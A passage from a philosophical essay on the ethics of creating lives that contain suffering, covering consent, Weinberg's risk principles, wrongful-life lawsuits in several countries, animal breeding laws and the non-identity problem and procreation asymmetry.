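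The comparison shows that the amount of harm matters, but Singh makes the shock worse without making the sunset any better, and a sunset is a far smaller benefit than Amy's 60 years of happiness. The gold case has a similar weakness, since the islanders already had plenty and, as Weinberg notes in passing, more money would do little for them. It's hard to find an everyday case with a pure benefit as large as Amy's, because an existing person who missed out on 60 years of happiness would be badly deprived, so giving them that happiness would also prevent a harm. Our intuitions about gold and sunsets may be a poor guide to Amy's case.

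Magnusson (2026) argues in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* that the replies based on parental authority, hypothetical consent and compensation are all less persuasive than they first appear, and that the consent argument remains a serious challenge.

### How much does it matter that people are glad to be alive?

Amy might say at the end of her life that she was glad somebody had pressed the button, but this would not mean that she had consented. Singh describes consent as something that happens between people, in which one gives another a right to act that the other would otherwise lack. Endorsement is only an attitude. Unlucky's delight at being rich doesn't mean that he gave Wealthy permission to drop the gold, though it could be evidence that he would have agreed, or that the gold was worth a broken arm to him.

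A thought experiment by Weinberg bears on how good this evidence is. Experimenters, acting out of curiosity, create intelligent beings called Peeps. The Peeps suffer a great deal, but most say they are glad to exist, even while wincing with pain, and some add that the wincing gives their lives meaning. A small minority find nothing good in their suffering, and some of those kill themselves. A pessimist will say that the experimenters have made people suffer and then wired them to like it, while an optimist will say that they have done most Peeps a favor. Weinberg calls this "a draw, of sorts".

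She takes the same attitude to human beings. Evolution may have made us too cheerful about life, but it may also have made us too gloomy, since anxious people notice danger and protect their young. Nobody can judge human life from outside it to find out which group is right, so she takes people's opinions of their own lives at face value. She does this even though she isn't especially glad to exist and says she doesn't understand why so many people love life.

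That seems too trusting in the case of the Peeps. If they would say they were glad to exist however bad their lives were, their saying so is no evidence of how good their lives are. Human opinions are better evidence because they respond at least partly to circumstances, as Smilansky's comparison of countries suggests. But when a creator has chosen what its creatures will think of their lives, their approval should count for much less.

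Even if most people are right to be glad they were born, they can't speak for those who aren't. Weinberg doesn't think the happiness of the majority makes up for the misery of the rest. She also doesn't accept that unhappy people can simply end their lives, because suicide is frightening and usually causes others great suffering.

### Procreation as a risk

Since parents can't know whether their child will be one of the unhappy ones, Weinberg thinks that having a child is not a gift but a risk, which parents impose on the child because they want to be parents. She considers this a legitimate and very important interest. We impose risks on one another all the time (even breathing can spread disease), and we allow this when the interest is strong enough and the risk is low enough. She proposes two principles for procreation:

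- **Motivation Restriction:** People who have a child must be motivated by the desire and intention to raise, love and nurture it.
- **Procreative Balance:** People may have a child only when it would not be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for being allowed to have children under those conditions.

The second principle adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be. In Weinberg's version, you choose a rule about having children, knowing that you will be born under it and must follow it if you want children yourself. A strict rule gives you a better start in life but less freedom to have children later. You know that you will exist whichever rule you choose. Derek Parfit thought this assumption unfair, like choosing rules that disadvantage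 women while knowing that you will be a man. Weinberg replies that women are real people who would lose out, whereas people who never exist lose nothing.

The principle takes account of what the parents would have to give up to do otherwise. When both parents carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, each child has a 25% chance of dying painfully at a very young age, and Weinberg thinks it would be irrational to accept that risk. She also thinks that two college students who are careless about birth control should wait two years to have a child, because waiting would be a small sacrifice and would probably give their child a much better start. But she would allow a couple in their thirties with low-paid jobs as home health aides to have a child who might grow up poorer than the students' child, because the couple's only alternative may be to have no children.

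Jensen objects that the principle sets no clear threshold for acceptable risk. For example, it doesn't explain why a 25% risk of a disease is too high or whether 5% would be. Weinberg accepts that there is more than one rational attitude to risk, and she would permit procreation where rational people could disagree, which makes her principle quite lenient in borderline cases.

*On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* (Magnusson 2022) sets out a stricter argument, that procreation is impermissible because it exposes the child to a risk of catastrophic harm that isn't necessary to advance the child's own essential interests. The two approaches differ over whether the parents' interests count. If they don't, it is hard to see what could justify the risk, since nobody needs to be created for their own sake. If they do, parents may sometimes put someone else at risk to enrich their own lives.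 We already accept smaller risks of this kind, such as driving for pleasure, but drivers share the danger with everyone else on the road.

Under Procreative Balance, Amy's 6 months of suffering would be exchanged for the freedom to have children, not for her 60 years of happiness, because the thought experiment assumes that you will exist anyway. Many people would accept 6 months of suffering in return for the freedom to have children, and that doesn't seem irrational, at least if the suffering isn't extreme. So the principle would probably permit a couple to have Amy if they wanted to raise her and could not have a child who would suffer less.

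Pummer's button is different because pressing it benefits only Amy. Someone who pressed it without wanting to raise her would fail the Motivation Restriction, and would have no interest of their own to weigh against her suffering. They would also fail the restriction in Eve's case, although Eve would never suffer.

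## When have courts and lawmakers treated creating a sufferer as a wrong?

Since the 1960s, disabled children have sued people whose mistakes led to their birth for damages. Lawyers usually call the child's suit a *wrongful-life* claim. If the parents sue over the same mistake for their own losses, such as the cost of caring for the child, that is a *wrongful-birth* claim.

Many wrongful-life cases have similar facts. A woman catches rubella (German measles) early in pregnancy, when it can severely damage the fetus. Her doctor wrongly tells her not to worry, and she gives birth to a disabled child, although she would have had an abortion if she had known the risk. The doctor didn't give her rubella and couldn't have cured the fetus. So unlike a child injured by a drug before birth, this child can't claim that a more careful doctor would have left them healthy, only that they would not have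 been born.

American lawyers first used the term "wrongful life" for suits by healthy children who complained of being born out of wedlock. Michael Kirby, who dissented in the High Court of Australia's *Harriton v Stephens* (2006), thought the term misleading for later suits by disabled children, because these children complain of their suffering and don't say that their existence is wrong or that their lives should end. He noted that some people had suggested "wrongful suffering" instead.

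### Comparing a life with nothing

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's decision in *Gleitman v. Cosgrove* (1967) set the pattern. Sandra Gleitman told her doctor that she had caught German measles about a month into her pregnancy, and she said he told her it would not affect the child. Her son Jeffrey was born in 1959 with serious defects of sight, hearing and speech. A medical expert testified that 20 to 50 percent of babies are born with defects when the mother has the disease in the first three months of pregnancy.

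Courts normally set damages by comparing the victim's condition with what it would have been if the defendant had taken proper care. For Jeffrey that meant comparing life with his disabilities to "the utter void of nonexistence", which the court said was impossible. It also rejected his parents' claims, partly because it could not weigh their distress and expense against the joys of parenthood and partly because it would not award damages for a lost chance to abort.

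The judges also wrote that if anyone could have asked Jeffrey before birth, he would almost surely have chosen life with defects over no life at all. But if nobody can compare his life with nonexistence, as the court held elsewhere in the judgment, it had no basis for guessing which he would prefer. It supported the guess by saying that people hold on to life however heavy its burdens. That is evidence about whether a life is worth continuing, and Benatar would say it is only weak evidence about whether a life is worth starting.

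New York's highest court reached a similar result for the child in *Becker v. Schwartz* (1978), which decided two cases together, but it ruled more favorably for the parents. Dolores Becker, who conceived at 37, said her doctors never told her that older mothers have a higher risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, or that a test was available. Hetty Park had lost a baby to kidney disease, and said her doctors told her the chance of it happening again was "practically nil". Her second child had the same inherited disease and died at two and a half.

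Jasen, who wrote the court's opinion, found two flaws in the children's claims. The law did not recognize being born disabled as an injury, and he thought philosophers and theologians were better placed to say whether it is better never to have been born. Even if it were an injury, courts had no way to calculate the damages. He also feared that people would sue over any birth that was less than perfect. But he allowed the parents to claim the cost of care, money they would not otherwise have spent. They could not claim for their distress, because a court would have to subtract the love they might still feel for their child.

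In *Becker v. Schwartz*, Fuchsberg agreed that the children should lose, but because nobody could show that their interests had suffered at all, rather than because of the difficulty of calculating damages. His objection is close to Feinberg's puzzle about harm and nonexistence.

England's Court of Appeal followed in 1982 with *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority*, another rubella case. The lead judge, Stephenson, said the girl's condition could not be compared with nonexistence, and that the doctors had caused her birth but not her disabilities. He also thought a duty to end a life before birth would undermine the sanctity of human life, and that allowing the claim could lead to suits over trivial abnormalities and suits by children against their mothers.

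*Harriton* is the most thorough treatment of the issue. Alexia Harriton was born in 1981, blind, deaf and with severe physical and intellectual disabilities, after a doctor assured her mother that the mother's illness was not rubella. The court dismissed Harriton's claim on May 9, 2006, with only Kirby dissenting. Susan Crennan, who wrote the main judgment, explained that a jury can understand a broken leg as a loss because people know what it is like to have a healthy one, but that nobody has experienced nonexistence and no expert witness can provide that knowledge.

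Kirby answered that judges routinely award damages for intangible things, including pain, damaged reputations and lost liberty, and don't refuse them just because the sum is hard to work out. Crennan agreed that difficulty is no reason to refuse damages, but said that this comparison was impossible. Alexia's lawyers also pointed out that courts sometimes allow doctors to withdraw treatment from a suffering patient, which seems to involve weighing life against death. Crennan replied that in those cases a judge chooses between two courses of treatment in the patient's best interests, and nobody has to prove a loss. Stretton argued in *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James* (2006) that the court's conclusions were unjustified.

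The philosophical replies to Feinberg's puzzle are of limited help to courts. A judge could agree with McMahan that Zeke's life is bad for him, even without comparing it to nonexistence, and that creating him was wrong. The judge might still be unable to award him anything, because damages for negligence are supposed to put victims in the position they would have been in without it. So these rulings show that an ordinary claim for damages is a poor way of dealing with the creation of a miserable person, but they are weak evidence about whether creating one is wrong.

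The courts also decided most of these cases without finding out how good or bad the child's life was. In *Harriton* the two sides agreed on a short statement of facts, so there was no full trial. A lower-court judge said those facts did not show that Alexia would have been better off unborn. Crennan observed that every human life is a changing mixture of pain and pleasure, and that nobody had claimed Alexia could not feel pleasure. She also asked whether doctors would owe the proposed duty only to people whose lives are not worth living, which would make a child's right to sue depend on how severe the disability was.

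### Paying for care but not for suffering

In *Curlender v. Bio-Science Laboratories* (1980), a California appeals court allowed a girl with Tay-Sachs disease to sue over her own birth. A laboratory had allegedly made a mistake in testing her parents for the gene, and she was expected to live to about four. The court said it had no need to "retreat into meditation on the mysteries of life", because she existed and was suffering through other people's negligence. She could claim for the pain she would endure and for the costs of her condition, but not for the 70 years or so that she might have lived without the disease, since she could never have had them.

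The court added that parents who knowingly went ahead with such a pregnancy might themselves have to pay for their child's suffering. California's legislature soon barred children from suing their parents for conceiving them or allowing them to be born.

Two years later, the Supreme Court of California overruled part of *Curlender* in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982). A specialist had told James and Donna Turpin that their daughter Hope had normal hearing, but she was totally deaf from an inherited condition. Before they learned this, they conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was also deaf. They said they would not have conceived her if they had known. In a casenote also called *Turpin v. Sortini*, Laufer describes the decision as the first by a state's highest court to allow a wrongful-life claim, although Joy got only part of what she asked for.

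The judges refused to say that life, however impaired, is always better than nonexistence. California already allowed terminally ill adults to refuse treatment that kept them alive, and the court could not be sure everyone would agree that a short and very painful life is better for a child than never existing. It doubted that a jury would ever find nonexistence preferable to being deaf. It still denied Joy *general damages*, which cover pain and suffering, because it saw no rational way to decide whether being born deaf had injured her or what sum would make up for it.

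Part of its reasoning comes close to the philosophical question about Amy. Under an established rule, if a wrongdoer harms someone and also benefits the same interest of theirs, the court should subtract the benefit where that is fair. Joy's pain and pleasure both affect the same interest, her well-being. The mistake that led to her deafness also gave her a life in which she could love and be loved. A court would therefore have to subtract the good from the bad, and the judges thought that nobody could measure either.

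They allowed Joy to claim *special damages*, here the cost of her teaching, training and hearing equipment. These costs are easy to measure, and being born had given her no financial benefit to offset them. The court also thought it odd for a child's care to depend on whether the parents were available to sue. By the same reasoning, if Amy's 6 months of suffering came from an illness, her happiness could offset the pain but not the hospital bill.

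Stanley Mosk dissented, calling it inconsistent to award the costs but deny all other damages for the same wrong. His objection has force, because if a court can't say whether Joy was injured by being born, it is hard to see what injury the money compensates.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey nevertheless reached the same compromise, after changing its position in stages. In 1979 it allowed parents to recover for their distress at the birth of a disabled child, partly because women by then had a constitutional right to abortion. In *Procanik by Procanik v. Cillo* (1984), it considered the claim of Peter Procanik, who was born with eye, heart and hearing problems after doctors misread his mother's rubella test. His parents had missed the deadline to sue. The court allowed Peter to recover his extraordinary medical expenses, but not damages for emotional distress or an impaired childhood.

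In a passage that the High Court of Australia quoted, the New Jersey judges said they based their decision on the needs of the living, not on the idea that "non-life is preferable to an impaired life". That is a reason to help Peter, but it doesn't explain why the doctors should pay. Crennan thought such awards made doctors liable for disabilities they had not caused, and said that Alexia was entitled to look to the state and her parents for support. By then Washington State had also adopted the compromise, but Kirby listed 24 American states where courts had rejected wrongful-life claims.

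In Europe, two supreme courts went further than California's. On November 17, 2000, France's Court of Cassation ruled that Nicolas Perruche, who was born severely disabled after a doctor and a laboratory failed to detect his mother's rubella, could claim compensation for the harm his disability caused him. Disability groups and doctors protested, and in March 2002 parliament passed a law under which nobody can claim damages merely for having been born. Children can still sue if a medical error caused their disability or made it worse. Parents can claim for their own losses if the error was serious, but not for the lifelong costs of the disability, which the law leaves to public support. On March 18, 2005, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that Kelly Molenaar, who was born with severe disabilities after a midwife failed to arrange genetic testing, could claim damages for her suffering as well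 as her costs.

None of the awards required a court to find that the child's life was bad overall. Joy Turpin could recover her costs even though the court thought her life was very probably worth living.

### Choosing which embryo to use

English law now allows some of these claims and bars others. The *Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976* lets children sue when someone's fault before their birth causes them to be born disabled, but with few exceptions they can't sue their own mothers. The judges in *McKay* read the Act as ruling out wrongful-life claims for children born after it came into force. In 1990, Parliament added an exception for children born disabled because of negligence in selecting an embryo. So a child with Tay-Sachs disease can sue a fertility clinic that carelessly selected the affected embryo. But a child conceived naturally can't sue a hospital for carelessly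 missing the disease during pregnancy, even though in both cases the child's only alternative was never to be born.

A more recent case, brought by Evie Toombes, widened the gap. She was born with a spinal defect after her mother had gone to a family doctor for advice before trying to conceive. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *“Wrongful Life” Revisited* (2021), the court had to decide whether the ban covered only children whose mothers would have had an abortion, or also children who would never have been conceived. Both sides agreed that Evie would not have been conceived if the doctor had done his job. The High Court let her claim go ahead in 2020, and another judge ruled in her favor after a trial in 2021. The judge found that with proper advice about folic acid, her mother would have waited and later had a healthy child, who would have been a different person from Evie.

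Britain also has rules that apply before anyone is born and don't require calculating damages. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires clinics to consider the welfare of any child who may be born from fertility treatment, including the child's need for "supportive parenting", before they treat a woman. The regulator's guidance tells clinics to refuse treatment if the child is likely to be at risk of significant harm or neglect. Clinics therefore look mainly for serious dangers in the child's future home and don't try to estimate whether the child's life as a whole will contain more good than bad.

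Under an amendment passed in 2008, if an embryo is known to have an abnormality that carries a significant risk of serious disability or illness, a clinic must not prefer it to one that isn't known to have such an abnormality. Some deaf people objected strongly because the rule would stop deaf couples from selecting an embryo in order to have a deaf child.

This test compares embryos, so it doesn't imply that a child with the condition would have a life not worth living. If all of a couple's embryos are affected, the rule against preferring an affected embryo doesn't prevent them from using one, although the clinic must still consider the child's welfare. The rule also applies only to people who need a clinic's help, so couples who conceive at home may take the same risks without needing approval.

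### Breeding animals that will suffer

Lawmakers have been much more willing to forbid creating animals that will suffer. Section 11b of Germany's Animal Welfare Act prohibits breeding vertebrates, or altering them by biotechnology, when existing knowledge gives reason to expect certain inherited harms. It applies when the offspring will have body parts or organs that are missing, unfit for normal use or deformed, and will suffer pain or other harm as a result. It also covers inherited behavioral disorders that involve suffering, and animals that people can't keep without causing them pain or avoidable suffering. Officials can order an owner to have an animal sterilized.

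"Harm" in this law includes more than felt pain. In 2015 a Berlin court upheld an order to neuter a hairless Sphynx cat because cats use their whiskers as a sense organ and his offspring could be expected to lack working ones. The law also has a large exception for animals needed for scientific purposes. A laboratory may therefore create mice with a painful inherited disease that a pet breeder would not be allowed to produce.

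Under Norway's Animal Welfare Act, breeding should produce robust, healthy animals that function well. Breeders must not pass on genes that harm an animal's physical or mental functioning or reduce its ability to behave naturally. The Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals, a charity, sued the national kennel club, two breed clubs and several breeders under these rules over the breeding of English bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels. English bulldogs often struggle to breathe, and Cavaliers are prone to heart disease and to having skulls too small for their brains.

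In January 2022 the Oslo District Court ruled that breeding bulldogs and Cavaliers in this way was illegal. Later that year an appeals court agreed about the Cavaliers but not the bulldogs, and in October 2023 Norway's Supreme Court also ruled against breeding Cavaliers. People could still own the dogs, and the rulings left room for crossing Cavaliers with healthier breeds.

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states agreed on the first EU-wide welfare standards for dogs and cats. The rules would ban mating close relatives, with some exceptions for local breeds, and breeding for exaggerated body shapes that put an animal's health at significant risk.

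German officials must have reason to expect one of the listed harms, Norwegian courts ask how the genes will affect an animal's functioning and health, and the European negotiators singled out extreme body shapes. But all three tests are about a trait and the harm it does. A breeder can't defend a litter of Cavaliers by arguing that the puppies' eight happy years before their hearts fail will outweigh the bad ones. If a similar test applied to people, it might forbid creating Amy, depending on what caused her 6 months of suffering, and her 60 years of happiness would be no defense.

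The lawmakers may have thought a Cavalier's life was worth living. They could still reasonably ignore its good years, because a breeder who gives up one mating can usually arrange another and produce a healthier dog that will also have good years. The ban then changes which dogs exist without reducing the number of happy dogs. This justification is much weaker when the only alternative is to create nobody, as in Pummer's button case or that of a couple whose embryos all carry the same disease.

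## Is anyone wronged when a happier being could have been created instead?

If a ban on breeding Cavaliers only changes which dogs exist, and the puppies it prevents would have had good lives overall, it is hard to say which dogs the ban protects. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem* and have discussed it mostly in relation to humans.

The problem arises because who exists depends on exactly when conception happens. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argued that if your parents had not conceived you when they did, you would never have existed. A child conceived a month later would have come from a different egg, and even a moment's delay would probably have meant a different sperm. He doubted that many of us would be here if nobody had invented railways or cars.

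Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), compares two women:

- **Ruth** is pregnant. Unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will have a disease that kills at the age of 40. With the treatment, the child will live to 80.
- **Clare** is not pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at 40. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to 80.

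Ruth's child loses 40 years of life if she refuses the treatment. Most people think Clare ought to wait too, even though her child loses nothing if she conceives now, because that child could only have lived for 40 years or never existed.

Parfit's Depletion case has the same structure on a much larger scale. A community can conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. But the choice affects whom people meet and when they have children, so after two centuries no one alive would have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, the community seems to have done nothing bad to them.

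David Boonin turned the problem into a formal argument, which Gardner, in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, sets out in a review of his 2014 book of the same name. Applied to Clare, his five premises are the first five claims below, and the sixth is the common judgment that they contradict:

1. Conceiving now does not make Clare's child worse off than that child would otherwise have been.
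2. An act harms people only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Clare's act does not harm anyone else.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
5. An act that wrongs nobody is not wrong.
6. Clare acts wrongly.

The first five imply that the sixth is false, so at least one of the six has to go.

The same problem arises in Amy's case if, as Pummer imagines, a second button would create Bobby. He would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. It seems wrong to create Amy when Bobby could be created instead, even if it would be fine to create her when the only alternative is to create nobody. But Amy's life is good, and she could not have had it without her 6 months of suffering. She can't complain that her creator should have given her Bobby's life, because Bobby would have been someone else.

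### A worse outcome with no victim

Parfit gave up claim 5. According to Woollard's *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?*, he replaced person-affecting principles with an impersonal principle of beneficence. His principle, which he called Q, says that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. On this principle, Clare should wait, even though her child would have no complaint if she didn't.

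Under Q, Clare has as much reason to wait as Ruth has to take the treatment, and Parfit thought this was correct. He imagined two medical programs, each of which would reduce the number of children with a certain disability by 1,000. One would treat women who are already pregnant. The other would find women with a temporary condition and advise them to delay conceiving for two months. Parfit thought it made no difference which program we chose, which became known as his "no difference" view.

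Harman (2009) disagrees in *Harming as Causing Harm*. The first program spares 1,000 particular people a disability, while the second means that 1,000 other people exist instead. Hause reports in an essay on the identity of AIs that many philosophers now think Clare's reasons are weaker than Ruth's. That seems right, since only Ruth's child can lose 40 years. But a weaker reason may be enough when acting on it takes Clare only two months.

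A more serious difficulty is that Q applies only when the same number of people would exist either way. It ranks Bobby above Amy, but it doesn't compare creating Amy with creating nobody. It may not even cover Depletion, because a policy that changes who exists for centuries will almost certainly also change how many people exist.

The obvious ways to extend Q have unwelcome results, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out:

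- **Maximize total welfare.** An enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could then be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.
- **Maximize average welfare.** It would then be wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else were happier still. And if everyone were in hell, adding people whose torment was slightly milder would be an improvement.
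- **Count a life as a gain only above some critical level.** Creating people with lives worth living could then be worse than creating people with miserable lives, if the first group fell below the level.

Some philosophers keep Q's restriction and require only that a creator choose a better-off person over a worse-off one, one for one. This requirement gives the right answer about Clare while assuming little, but another principle has to settle the choice between creating Amy and creating nobody.

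### Pain as a harm without any comparison

Those who think Clare wrongs her child have to give up a different claim. Harman (2004) gives up claim 2 in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*. In her view, people who cause somebody pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harm that person, even if the person would not otherwise have existed. A surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient by cutting him open, but is justified because the patient would otherwise have suffered more and died. On this view, Clare harms her child by causing an early death, and Amy's creator harms Amy by causing her suffering.

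Harman then asks whether anything justifies the harm. Clare's child will enjoy many good things, but so would the child she could have in two months. These parallel benefits give her no reason to conceive now rather than later, so the harm has no justification. The same reasoning implies that it is wrong to create Amy when Bobby could be created instead. If the alternative is to create nobody, Amy's happiness does count in favor of creating her, and Harman thinks the benefits of an ordinary life are large enough to justify its harms.

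One objection is that Clare's child will probably be glad to be alive. Harman answers with the case of a man whose imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his character so much that his life was better overall. He doesn't wish it had never happened, yet the Nazis plainly wronged him. The case is a good counterexample to the idea that only people who are made worse off can have a complaint. It is less helpful for judging what Clare did, because the prisoner could have lived without being imprisoned, while her child could not have lived without the disease.

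Harman is less sure what to say about a woman whose children would all be deaf. In 2004 she thought the answer might depend on how much the woman would lose by remaining childless. By 2009 she denied that such a loss could ever justify the harm, because we generally may not harm others to spare ourselves hardship. She allowed that the loss might excuse the harm. Her later view is stricter than Weinberg's, on which the parents' interest in having a child carries great weight.

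Hanser (2009), in *Harming and Procreating*, doubts that parents in such cases harm their child at all. He describes a doctor who improves a patient's eyesight from 20/250 to 20/200. The patient now has an impairment, 20/200 vision, that he would not have had without the operation, but the doctor hasn't harmed him, because his sight would otherwise have been worse. We can't make this comparison for a child who would otherwise not have existed, because that child would have had no eyesight to compare.

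Harman replies that the doctor didn't cause the patient's visual impairment, because the patient already had it, whereas a woman who conceives a blind child does cause the child to be blind. Hanser thinks this reply still relies on comparing blindness with the alternative. We don't notice the comparison because, for someone who exists anyway, the alternative to being blind is always to see better.

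Under Hanser's own test, an agent harms a person if something the agent did explains why the person is in a bad state *rather than a better one*. He applies it to a doctor who wakes a patient from an otherwise permanent coma into a life of mild pain. The doctor harmed the patient if the waking procedure caused the pain, but not if an older condition did. By the same test, Amy's creator might harm her if the button injured her in creating her, but not if her suffering came from her genes. If the creator knew about the suffering in both cases, it seems odd for the permissibility of creating Amy to depend on this difference.

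### Saving the person who will suffer more

Hanser also objects to Harman's claim that parallel benefits can't justify a harm. Suppose you can save only one of two people from death. You can save the first without hurting him, but the second only by breaking his arm. Surely you may save the second. Yet on Harman's claim, saving his life can't justify breaking his arm, because saving the first would provide a parallel benefit without the harm, so you would have to save the first.

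Pummer's version is closer to Amy and Bobby. You can save either Dylan, who will then have 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering, or Ester, who will have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. If Amy's pain makes it wrong to create her instead of Bobby, then Dylan's pain seems to make it wrong to save him instead of Ester. Applied widely, this reasoning would mean leaving people to die because they had a painful illness ahead of them.

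Harman answers a similar objection about a case where she can give a benefit to either Ben or Sally, but only Sally would get a migraine from it. Harman agrees that choosing Sally would be permissible, so she restricts her claim to people whose existence depends on the act. Sally would still exist and would miss out if Ben got the benefit, whereas the child Clare would have conceived now would not miss out on anything if Clare waited, because that child would never exist.

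Pummer offers two further replies. First, the strong reason to save Dylan in particular makes it permissible to save him, even if the reason to save Ester is slightly stronger. Second, fairness may require giving each of them an equal chance of being saved. Neither reply applies to Amy and Bobby, since nobody has to create either of them and neither has a claim to a fair chance of existing.

These replies explain why we can prefer Bobby to Amy without preferring Ester to Dylan. Harman admits, though, that hers only removes an objection and doesn't show that her restricted claim is true. Her reply also assumes that nobody misses out by never existing, so it won't persuade people who think we have as much reason to create happy lives as to save them.

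### Wronging people without harming them

James Woodward rejected claim 4 in a 1986 paper. He described an airline agent who refuses to sell a man called Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The agent has saved Smith's life but has still violated his right not to suffer discrimination. Woodward thought that people poisoned by an earlier generation's waste could have a complaint of this kind even if they owed their existence to the policy that produced the waste.

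The approach works well for Gregory Kavka's case, in which a rich man pays a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. Even if the child's life is worth living, the couple seem to violate its right not to be a slave. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the approach may also condemn acts that aren't wrong. If a couple are slaves themselves and can't escape, any child of theirs will also be a slave, and it is far from clear that they would do wrong by having one. One response is that only the first couple exploit their child, but then what makes their act wrong is the exploitation rather than the violated right.

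Parfit objected that people who are glad to exist would waive such rights. He had in mind something like emergency heart surgery on an unconscious patient, where we assume the patient would agree. But surgeons operate to prevent a death, whereas creating someone doesn't save them from any harm, so Shiffrin's objection to presuming consent for a pure benefit applies to Parfit's argument too.

Harman's objection is harder to answer. She complains that Woodward doesn't explain why people have the rights he attributes to them and not others, and that he finds no violated right when a temporary condition makes a child genetically deaf. It is equally hard to name a right that Amy's creator violates. If Amy had a right not to suffer for 6 months, creating her would violate it even if the alternative was to create nobody, and most parents would have violated the same right.

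### Accepting that Clare does nothing wrong

Boonin accepts claims 1 to 5, at least for cases like Clare's, and rejects claim 6. In his example, Wilma can conceive a blind child, Pebbles, now, or take a pill every day for two months and then conceive a sighted child, Rocks. He concludes that conceiving Pebbles isn't wrong. He thinks our intuitions mislead us because, in ordinary life, a choice that results in people being badly off has usually made them worse off. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that this explains their own intuitions, since they clearly distinguish being badly off from being made worse off and still think that Depletion is wrong.

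In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* (2019), Boonin responds to Gardner's account, on which Wilma harms Pebbles because Pebbles would be better off existing without her blindness. His strongest argument is that Wilma did the best she possibly could for Pebbles, so Pebbles has no reason to resent her or to expect an apology. He adds that, by Gardner's standard, all parents harm their children by conceiving them without X-ray vision. Harman can avoid this second objection because she compares people with a normal, healthy human being. But the first also applies to her account, and makes it doubtful that Pebbles has been *wronged*, even if Wilma's act was wrong.

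Boonin also has a positive argument for his conclusion. If the choice is between a blind child and no child, it is not wrong to have the blind child. If the choice is between no child and a sighted child, it is not wrong to have no child. He infers that if the choice is between a blind child and a sighted one, it is not wrong to have the blind child.

Gardner replies that an act can be permissible even when there is a reason against it. Conceiving a blind child might be permissible when it is a woman's only chance to be a parent, but not when she could easily have a sighted child.

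One of Pummer's rescue cases suggests that the inference itself is unreliable. In this case, saving anyone would require a great sacrifice from you. If you can either save Albert or do nothing, you may do either. You may also do nothing rather than save both Albert and Betty. But if you could save both with the same sacrifice as saving Albert alone, it would be wrong to save only Albert.

### Looking beyond whether a life is worth living

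Suppose a law allowed people to create any being whose life would be worth living. An official applying it to Clare would ask how good her child's life was likely to be, but would have no reason to ask whether she could wait. The law would also let Kavka's couple conceive their child for the $50,000, unless another law stopped them. And it would allow a community to use up its resources until its descendants' lives were only just worth living.

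Objecting to any of this requires a rule that considers more than the balance of good and bad in the life itself. In Clare's case, the rule must also consider what else she could have done, as Britain's embryo rule does.

Such a rule also has to specify what it compares. Clare's first possible child might suffer no more than the second but die sooner. A rule that compared only suffering would favor Bobby over Amy but leave Clare free to conceive now. A rule that compared overall welfare would require Clare to wait, but it might also require parents to have the happiest child they could. Harman's view falls between the two. She thinks we have strong reasons to create the least seriously harmed child, not the happiest one. She counts early death as a harm, so on her view Clare should still wait.

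## Why would misery forbid creating a life if happiness does not require it?

Clare could also have no child at all, and hardly anyone thinks that would be wrong. The second child she might have would live happily to 80, but this doesn't seem to oblige her to have the child. If the child were going to be miserable, most people would say she was obliged not to have it. Anyone who accepts this procreation asymmetry needs to explain why happiness and misery count so differently.

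*Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) sets two tests for an explanation of the procreation asymmetry. First, it must show why we have no reason to do what is good for people by creating them, similar to our reasons to do what is good for existing people, such as saving their lives. Second, if a future child's misery is a reason against creating it, the explanation must show why a future child's happiness isn't a reason in favor.

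The idea that harming people is generally worse than failing to benefit them can't fully explain the asymmetry, as Frick points out. Creating a miserable person seems about as bad as making an existing person miserable, but creating a happy person seems much less important than making an existing person happy. A general difference between harms and benefits doesn't explain why it matters so much more for happiness than for misery whether the person already exists.

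### The cost of having children

Perhaps people have no duty to create happy children because having children is so demanding. *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (Chappell 2016) defends this explanation. Chappell thinks it is good when people with excellent lives come into existence, and that we have a moral reason to create such people. But pregnancy alone is arguably a bigger sacrifice than giving up a kidney, and someone must then raise the child or give it up for adoption. A duty to have children would be intrusive even for people who want them, just as a duty to have sex would be intrusive for people who enjoy it. A duty not to have a miserable child is no great burden, because no decent person wants to have a miserable child.

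Chappell compares having children with giving to charity. Most people think we don't have to give away everything we own to help the global poor, but they don't conclude that the welfare of the poor is worthless. In the same way, the lack of a duty to have children doesn't show that a happy child's life has no value.

If Chappell is right, the asymmetry should disappear when creating people requires almost no sacrifice. He imagines that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, inaccessible realm unless you pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have a reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong.

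The example makes it hard to believe that happy lives count for nothing, but it is less convincing as evidence of a duty to create them. A colony might have a culture and a history that seem worth having for their own sake, and stopping something that is about to happen can feel like taking it away. Pummer's button is a simpler test, because pressing it creates only Eve and requires no sacrifice. People who think it would be wrong not to press it can accept Chappell's explanation. Those who still think they may leave it unpressed need an explanation that doesn't depend on sacrifice.

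### Reasons that depend on somebody existing

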